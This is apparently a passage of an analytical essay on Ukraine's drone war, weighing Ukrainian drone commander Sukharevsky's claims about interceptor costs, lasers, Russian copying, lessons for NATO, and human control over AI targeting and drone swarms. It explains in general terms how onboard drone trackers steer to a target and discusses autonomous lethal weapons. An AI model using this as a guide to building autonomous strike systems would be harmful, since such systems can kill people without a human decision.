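The improvement also relies on scarce weapons. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters brought down 40% of the jet-powered drones and that Ukraine had trouble getting air-to-air missiles for the fighters. A faster interceptor drone, the STING S, was moving towards mass production in September after its first kills. Manufacturers said a few days later that building enough of the new interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months, so Ukraine may not have enough of this cheap defence before spring 2027.

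### The laser called Tryzub

Sukharevsky announced in December 2024 that Ukraine had a laser weapon, Tryzub ("trident"), which could already shoot down "planes" at altitudes above 2 kilometres. He may have meant fixed-wing drones, since he told Reuters the laser had hit those in tests. By February 2025 he was speaking more vaguely of "certain targets at specific altitudes" (Vialko, *Ukraine uses laser technology capable of striking targets at specific altitudes*). Later that month he promised a "very serious statement" in the coming months (Interfax-Ukraine, *Sukharevsky on laser weapons*, 2025).

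In April his branch showed the Tryzub laser and said it had a range of 3 kilometres against attack drones, bombs and missiles, and 10 kilometres for blinding a target's sensors. The army cleared it for combat only in September 2026, and the first unit was learning to use it in November, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Defense Forces Begin Combat Deployment of the Tryzub Laser* (2026). In tests it disabled a Shahed's thermal camera at up to 5 kilometres, half the advertised distance, and it has to be closer to destroy a target. A soldier in the unit called jet-powered Shaheds "a bit challenging".

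A different Ukrainian laser, Blysk, made the first combat kill. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) quotes an adviser to Zelensky's office who said Blysk had destroyed a jet-powered Shahed near an important infrastructure site. Its maker says it has a range of 1 kilometre. A laser costs almost nothing to fire, but is very expensive to set up and much less effective in bad weather. For now it looks like a way to protect a few valuable sites. Sukharevsky was right that the project was promising, though he made it sound closer to battlefield use than it was.

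### The "elementary mathematics" of air defence

Sukharevsky told Reuters that the economics of drones were "just elementary mathematics". He asked how much a missile that shoots down a Shahed costs, and how much it costs to deploy a ship, a plane and an air-defence system to fire it. His questions concern the cost exchange, which compares what the defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker spent on it.

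CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed costs about $35,000, so an attack with 100 of them would cost $3.5 million. A single Patriot missile costs about $4 million. razomua.media's *Ukraine 400 Times More Effective at Intercepting "Shaheds"* reports Zelensky's figures of $3,000 to $5,000 for an interceptor drone and about $10,000 to stop one Shahed, which implies two or three interceptors per target. The $500,000 missile price in the table is illustrative and represents a missile cheaper than a Patriot.

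| Defence | Cost per Shahed | Cost for 100 | Spent per dollar of Russia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Patriot missile each | $4 million | $400 million | $114 |
| One cheaper missile each | $500,000 | $50 million | $14 |
| Two or three interceptor drones each | $10,000 | $1 million | $0.29 |

The first row is an extreme case, since Ukraine needs its Patriots for ballistic missiles. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported a Ukrainian consultant's estimate from January 2023 that downing a drone with a missile cost up to seven times as much as launching the drone. The total in the last row may be too high. The maker of the Sting interceptor told Fox News that it could produce one for as little as $1,400 and that 90% succeeded, which would bring the total below $160,000. But some of the hundred drones would be decoys worth only several thousand dollars, against which an interceptor drone saves little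 or no money.

Some military writers object to this comparison. Shiffer (2024), a US Navy commander, argues in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* that judging air defence by the price of the munitions is a fallacy, because the calculation should include the value of what the defence saves. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that good air defence keeps enemy aircraft away, and that the calculation leaves out the attacks this prevents.

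The misses matter for the same reason. If interceptor drones stopped 90 of the 100 Shaheds and the $500,000 missiles stopped 98, the missiles would stop eight more Shaheds for an extra $49 million. They would be worth the money if each of those eight would have done more than about $6 million of damage. This could easily be true at a power station, and people's lives count as well, but it is much less likely over open fields.

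But the objection does not refute Sukharevsky's point, because the attacker can come back the next night. Russia has often accepted losing more than 75% of its drones, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, and its campaign has depleted Ukraine's stock of expensive Western missiles. A defender who can afford each missile may still run out of them. It is therefore sensible to use cheap weapons first and save missiles for whatever threatens the most valuable sites.

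Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that jet-powered drones upset this arrangement by getting past the cheap weapons. When an F-16 has to fire a missile at one, the exchange moves back towards the second row of the table.

### Does Russia mostly copy?

"The Russians are playing catch-up, largely copying our innovations," Sukharevsky said in 2024. He accepted that Russia had the factories for mass production but thought Ukraine was more inventive. He credited this to decentralisation, which lets people at the front find solutions without waiting for orders.

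The order of events often supports him, because Ukraine usually moved first. Russia established a drone branch in November 2025, 17 months after Ukraine. Sukharevsky's units had a carrier drone in service by February 2025, and Ukrainian forces first shot down a Russian Orlan carrying two FPV drones that August. ISW judged in autumn 2025 that Russia was trying to catch up in naval drones, and Russia still lacked good interceptors and a stable satellite link for its drones. This doesn't prove that Russia copied Ukraine, because two armies with the same problem may reach the same solution.

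Developing a weapon first has not always brought an advantage. Ukraine tried fibre-optic drones before Russia did, but Russia was the first to field them in large numbers. Jet-powered Shaheds derive from an Iranian design, and Russia's achievement was to launch thousands of them. A Ukrainian military spokesperson said in September, "Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale" (Mukhina, 2026). Russia has also developed its own ideas, including fibre-optic relay drones with a claimed reach of 50 to 60 kilometres and camera-equipped Shaheds that have hit moving trains.

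Brovdi gave the most detailed account of this growth in May 2026. He said Russia's drone troops had increased from 86,000 at the start of the year to 114,000, with 168,000 planned by its end. He acknowledged that some of the figures might be inflated, but adding 7,000 troops a month would be enough to reach the target. Russia had also cut the price of a Molniya drone from $3,000–4,000 to $1,500 and ordered 1.1 million of them, for a total of about $1.65 billion. An average Ukrainian brigade already faced up to 60 Molniyas a day.

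Ukraine's drone production is spread across so many manufacturers that no single strike can stop it, and units can get drones made for their own needs. But it also meant that by 2025 the Unmanned Systems Forces were using more than 250 models of very uneven quality. Certification rules introduced in December 2024 were meant to fix this but slowed deliveries instead. In June 2025 the defence ministry launched a platform that let brigades order FPV drones directly from selected suppliers.

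Ukraine has shown that it can scale up too. Its interceptors went from a few models in mid-2025 to mass production within months, and Harasym and colleagues found that Russian drone launches declined noticeably after interceptors inflicted heavy losses in May 2026. By then, Brovdi's forces were hitting 35,000 to 40,000 targets a month. In November, a Ukrainian brigade said that one of its ground robots had shot down a jet-powered Shahed, the sort of improvisation Sukharevsky admired.

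His claim was therefore fairer in 2024 than it is now. Ukraine probably still has the edge in new ideas, but Russia is no longer just following, and the advantage goes to whichever side first turns a good idea into weapons in large numbers. Ukraine already has an interceptor that works against the jet-powered drones, but it needs thousands more.

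## His advice to other armies and his view of AI in weapons

Sukharevsky told Reuters in February 2025 that, from what he saw and heard, "not a single NATO army is ready to resist the cascade of drones". He had given his reasons six months earlier in the Ukrinform interview. He said dozens of countries had helped Israel repel a single Iranian attack in 2024, while Ukraine faced similar attacks every day. He asked who else could hold off waves of Shaheds without a coalition, or counter massed FPV drones.

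The example is weaker than he suggested. Iran also fired cruise and ballistic missiles, which are harder to stop than Shaheds, and only a handful of countries, including the United States, Britain and Jordan, helped Israel shoot them down. Ukraine also relies on allies for its Patriots. But one successful night is poor evidence of how long a defence would last, and he was right to ask what these countries would do if the drones kept coming.

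### Poland and the Gulf

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland, mostly from Belarus. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) reports that 21 appeared in Polish airspace and that Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. The drones were probably Gerberas, a cheap type that Russia often uses as a decoy. Debris, probably from a NATO missile, damaged a house.

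Litnarovych's *Russian Drone Swarm Exposes NATO's Air Defense Gaps After Poland Incursion* gives a slightly lower count of 19 drones, which makes NATO's success rate about 16%. In a similar overnight raid, Ukraine reportedly destroyed 413 of 458, or 90%. The comparison is a little unfair because Ukraine is at war, while a NATO pilot over Polish villages in peacetime has good reasons not to fire at everything.

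NATO's commander in Europe, General Alexus Grynkewich, called the operation "highly successful". He added that he did not want his troops "thinking about how much their weapons cost" (Pavliuk and Romanenko, 2025, *NATO insists F-35 interception of Russian drone attack on Poland was effective*). Ignoring cost is sensible against 21 drones on one night, but against 458 a night it would soon exhaust NATO's weapon stocks. The American think tank CFR advised NATO to put systems with a low cost per shot on its border. The raid on Poland showed that NATO lacked such systems there, but it was too small to count as a cascade.

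The Iran war of 2026 was a harder test. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Iran fired Shaheds and missiles at countries across the Middle East. In early March, Zelensky said 11 governments had asked for Ukrainian help against the drones. They included neighbours of Iran, European states and the United States, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Ukraine sent teams to Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Ukraine also sent experts and interceptor drones at Washington's request to help defend American bases in Jordan, the Kyiv Independent reported.

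By 20 March, Ukraine was helping five Middle Eastern countries shoot down Iranian drones, while President Trump was saying that he did not need Kyiv's help (Arhirova, 2026). But his government had asked for "specific support" against Shaheds about two weeks earlier (Fortune, 2026).

The request is the best evidence for Sukharevsky's warning, because it came from NATO's strongest member. But it supports only half of what he said. The Gulf states are not in NATO, and the requests concerned long-range drones. The events in Poland and the Gulf did not test a NATO army against the thousands of FPV drones it would meet on a front like Ukraine's.

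### What he thought others should learn

Sukharevsky said he told Ukraine's allies, "This is what I will teach you and you will come to learn." His first lesson was to create a separate drone branch, which he thought would make the use of drones "widespread and systematic". This is also the easiest part of his advice to copy, and perhaps not the most useful. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study from the Australian Army's research centre, describes how Ukraine also created dedicated specialisms for drone operators and put drone companies inside its brigades. Since units outside the branch destroy most of the targets, a smaller army could probably get much of the benefit from those companies and a good school.

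Sukharevsky put trained pilots ahead of the number of drones, though he cared about numbers too. In 2024, Online.UA's *Ukraine can bypass Russia's army by drone number* quoted him as saying that Ukraine might even win on quantity.

In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), a discussion with three Ukrainians who joined the war effort as civilians, Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov recalled learning to use a Stinger missile from YouTube. He later built an air-defence school far from the front and asked the brigades how many soldiers they would send. They answered "zero", because they could train people faster at the front and still have them available to fight. Armies at peace have time to run schools, but without a front they need training grounds with realistic jamming. Viktoriia Honcharuk, who represented Ukraine's Third Army Corps in the discussion, said that every Ukrainian recruit now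 practises shooting at small drones with a shotgun, and that she did not see other armies doing this.

His third lesson was that manufacturers should deal directly with the soldiers who use their drones. Molloy's account of radio frequencies shows why. In 2023, FPV drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. By 2025, they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. An army that ordered drones in 2023 for delivery two years later would probably have received radios that the enemy already knew how to jam.

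Decentralised command is harder for other armies to copy. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that it was Ukraine's "key strength" and traced it to a society that relies on "horizontal connections", unlike Russia's. Other armies could learn little from national character alone, but Honcharuk gave a more practical explanation. He said that in 2022 civilians with no military training joined the army in large numbers, tried ideas unofficially and had to show results before commanders accepted them.

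Interceptor drones began this way, and Ukraine's establishment resisted them. Vorobiov described a meeting in about spring 2025 at which a senior officer asked a room of air-defence chiefs, most of them colonels, whether they believed drones could intercept Shaheds. Vorobiov, then a junior lieutenant, was the only one to raise his hand. A professional army cannot recruit a whole population of amateurs, but it can let units experiment and then adopt what works.

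The last lesson was to send machines in place of soldiers. Sukharevsky expected every state, "from North Korea to the United States", to move its soldiers away from enemy fire, because a machine is worth so little compared with a life. The experience of Honcharuk, a former combat medic, shows why armies would try this. Drones pushed the medics back 2 kilometres from the positions, then further, and sometimes as far as 15. On her last stay at the front, she listened over the radio as wounded soldiers died because nobody could reach them.

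Jack Watling, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, nevertheless doubts that drones will replace soldiers, according to Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*. Infantry still live in dugouts along the front, which supports his view.

### Can the weaker side win with drones?

Sukharevsky told Reuters that drones allow an "asymmetrical response" when the enemy is "larger, stronger and on the attack". By April 2025 he was going further, saying that a country "without a navy can destroy a navy" and that a country with almost no aviation can paralyse air bases, according to dev.ua.

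His evidence was the deep strikes of 2024, when his units used more than 3,500 drones in more than 220 operations, roughly one operation a day between the branch's founding in June and the end of the year. He put the drones' confirmed range at 2,000 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press.

The figures count launches, so they are much weaker evidence of damage. The dev.ua summary adds that his units hit 40 pieces of critical infrastructure in Russia. Even if each hit came from a separate operation, fewer than one operation in five hit such a target, although others probably had military targets. His units also carried out only part of the campaign. Ukraine says it made 100,000 larger, long-range drones that year.

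The Black Sea is his better example. He compared Ukraine's success there to historic victories by badly outmatched navies. Naval drones sank Russian warships and helped drive much of the fleet from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to ports further east. But "destroy" is too strong, and missiles caused some of the losses, including the sinking of the flagship *Moskva* in 2022. Geography also helped, because Turkey closed the straits to both sides' warships and Russia could not bring in replacements from its other fleets.

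The stronger side can buy drones too. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (August 2025) found that Russia's drones were giving it important advantages and helping it advance. In *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, gives Gaza as the counterexample, where a much more powerful army used drones together with AI systems that produced targets about ten times faster than before.

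In Sudan's civil war, drones from Egypt, Turkey and Iran helped the army retake the capital, Khartoum. The rival Rapid Support Forces then used Chinese drones, supplied through the United Arab Emirates, to help capture El Fasher. The advantage there seems to have depended more on foreign suppliers than on which side was stronger. Drones probably help a weaker side most when its enemy depends on a few expensive, exposed things such as warships, refineries and parked bombers.

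### Armies with air power

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, agrees with Sukharevsky that armies need to defend against drones. In RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, he calls such protection essential for any NATO army that may have to fight Russia. But he thinks it would be a mistake for NATO to rely on masses of small drones for its own firepower.

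He argues that Russia has more practice at stopping drones than anyone else, so by relying on them NATO would be choosing the weapon its enemy is best practised at stopping. He also argues that drones kill so many Russians partly because mines hold them up and artillery forces them to spread out. Without mines and artillery, Russia could protect itself from drones more easily. Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it was short of shells, and many of its commanders still prefer artillery and guided anti-tank missiles for stopping an assault, because these weapons respond faster and destroy vehicles more reliably. The slowness of FPV drones could matter a great deal in a war of movement, though it matters less on a static front.

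Unlike Ukraine, NATO could also use jets to attack the vehicles and dugouts that Ukraine attacks with FPV drones. Once NATO aircraft had suppressed the enemy's air defences, each jet could drop several guided bombs per flight, at $20,000 to $30,000 a bomb. Bronk would use cheap drones mainly to draw the fire of Russian air defences so that better weapons get through.

The argument depends on how soon NATO could break through those defences. Bronk believes this is possible but says it needs urgent investment. If it took months, NATO's soldiers would face drone attacks throughout, much as Ukraine's do. The Iran war is also a warning, because Iranian drones were still striking the Gulf states ten days into the war, even though the United States and Israel had powerful air forces over Iran.

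Distance and terrain also limit what other countries can borrow from Ukraine. One of Molloy's interviewees said his unit's modified Mavics could fly 15 kilometres out and 15 back. That range is valuable above a trench in Donbas but of little use over the sea approaches to Australia. Molloy strongly favours learning from Ukraine but warns that the findings, which draw on interviews with 38 people, are not "universal or definitive".

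### Automated targeting and the human decision

Sukharevsky's one firm rule about AI was that a human must decide whether to strike. He stated it when Reuters asked about automated targeting, where the rule is easy to apply.

The pilot flies the drone by radio and selects a target on the camera image. In a basic system, the software then stores that patch of the image. In every new frame, it finds the closest match, measures how far the match has drifted from the centre of the picture and steers the drone to bring it back. The camera and the computer are both on board, so this continues even if jamming cuts the link.

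The pilot therefore chooses the target before the software takes over. If the pilot selects a vehicle from 500 metres away and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the software steers for about 18 seconds. A simple tracker follows a pattern without recognising what it is, and Feldstein mentions efforts to make such drones lock on to the wrong object. If the link is down during that time, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian walks into the camera's view.

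Sukharevsky believed that at least half of Ukraine's frontline drone units were using such systems "to some degree", and that most combat drones would eventually use them. A few months later, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale as of early June 2025. Both statements can be true because he was counting units, not drones. If half the units had the software on a tenth of their drones, only 5% of all drones would have it. Molloy found that by mid-2026 manufacturers had progressively added automatic guidance for the end of the flight, which supports at least the direction of Sukharevsky's forecast.

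### Swarm against swarm

In April 2025 Sukharevsky went much further, telling RBC-Ukraine that in the next major war one swarm of drones would fight another, and people would only observe and adjust. People in that role probably could not decide on each strike.

Suppose two swarms of 100 drones are flying towards each other, each at 200 kilometres an hour, and detect each other 3 kilometres apart. They will meet in 27 seconds. An operator who needs five seconds to check and approve each target can approve five in that time, so each side would need 20 operators for the first encounter alone. According to Online.UA, Serhii Kupriienko, who runs the drone-software company Swarmer, says from experience that operators struggle to manage more than five drones and that managing 10 or 20 is almost impossible.

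At that speed, a human could still decide to launch the swarm and set its area, its time limit and the kinds of target it may attack, but the software would choose the individual targets. The human would be making a real decision, though a different one from picking out a vehicle on a screen. A person could also watch the swarm, ready to stop it, but 27 seconds leaves little time to notice a mistake.

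Sukharevsky's rule and his forecast are easiest to reconcile if the rule is meant to protect people and the forecast is about machines destroying machines. Letting software choose which Shahed to ram endangers few lives if no crewed aircraft are nearby. But the winning swarm would presumably go on to attack the soldiers below, and his rule would then require a person to choose the targets again. Sukharevsky did not say where he would draw the line. He may not have seen a conflict, since he was predicting this kind of war rather than recommending it.

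Others disagree about how much to hand over to AI. Vorobiov wants a person to have "the last word". Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, said in Malay Mail's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?* (2026) that nobody can yet trust the technology to judge what is a valid target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes autonomy software for drones, wants "massively scalable full autonomy" and fears what will happen if Russia gets it first. His fear has some basis, since an April 2026 report by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, cited in the same article, concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

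### How far swarms have come

Swarmer has used early versions of its software in combat since April 2024. In one mode, the software sends several drones to an area and human pilots take over for the attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes by themselves. A human chooses the target in both modes, so they are closer to Sukharevsky's rule than to his forecast.

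The large swarms he described had not arrived by spring 2026. In May, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said swarms were "in the testing phase", and a deputy commander-in-chief said mass deployment was possible "in the coming years". Several Ukrainian companies were also developing interceptor swarms that a single operator could control, according to RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). A Ukrainian member of parliament had suggested in dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator* that such swarms might reach the front in 2026, which looks too optimistic with under a month of the year left.

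Russia has moved in the same direction with the Shahed. Captain Max Maslii, an air-defence officer who took part in the CSIS discussion, said that Shaheds now form networks in the air, pass data to one another and send video back to Russia. Sharing data is a step towards a true swarm.

### The talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that month, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, that experts have two years to draft a text. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has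 also resisted binding rules.

Many governments could probably accept Sukharevsky's rule as he worded it, because it leaves "decide" undefined. The drafters will have to settle whether a commander who chooses an area and a type of target has decided on each strike that follows. They may not do so before the first large swarms reach the front.
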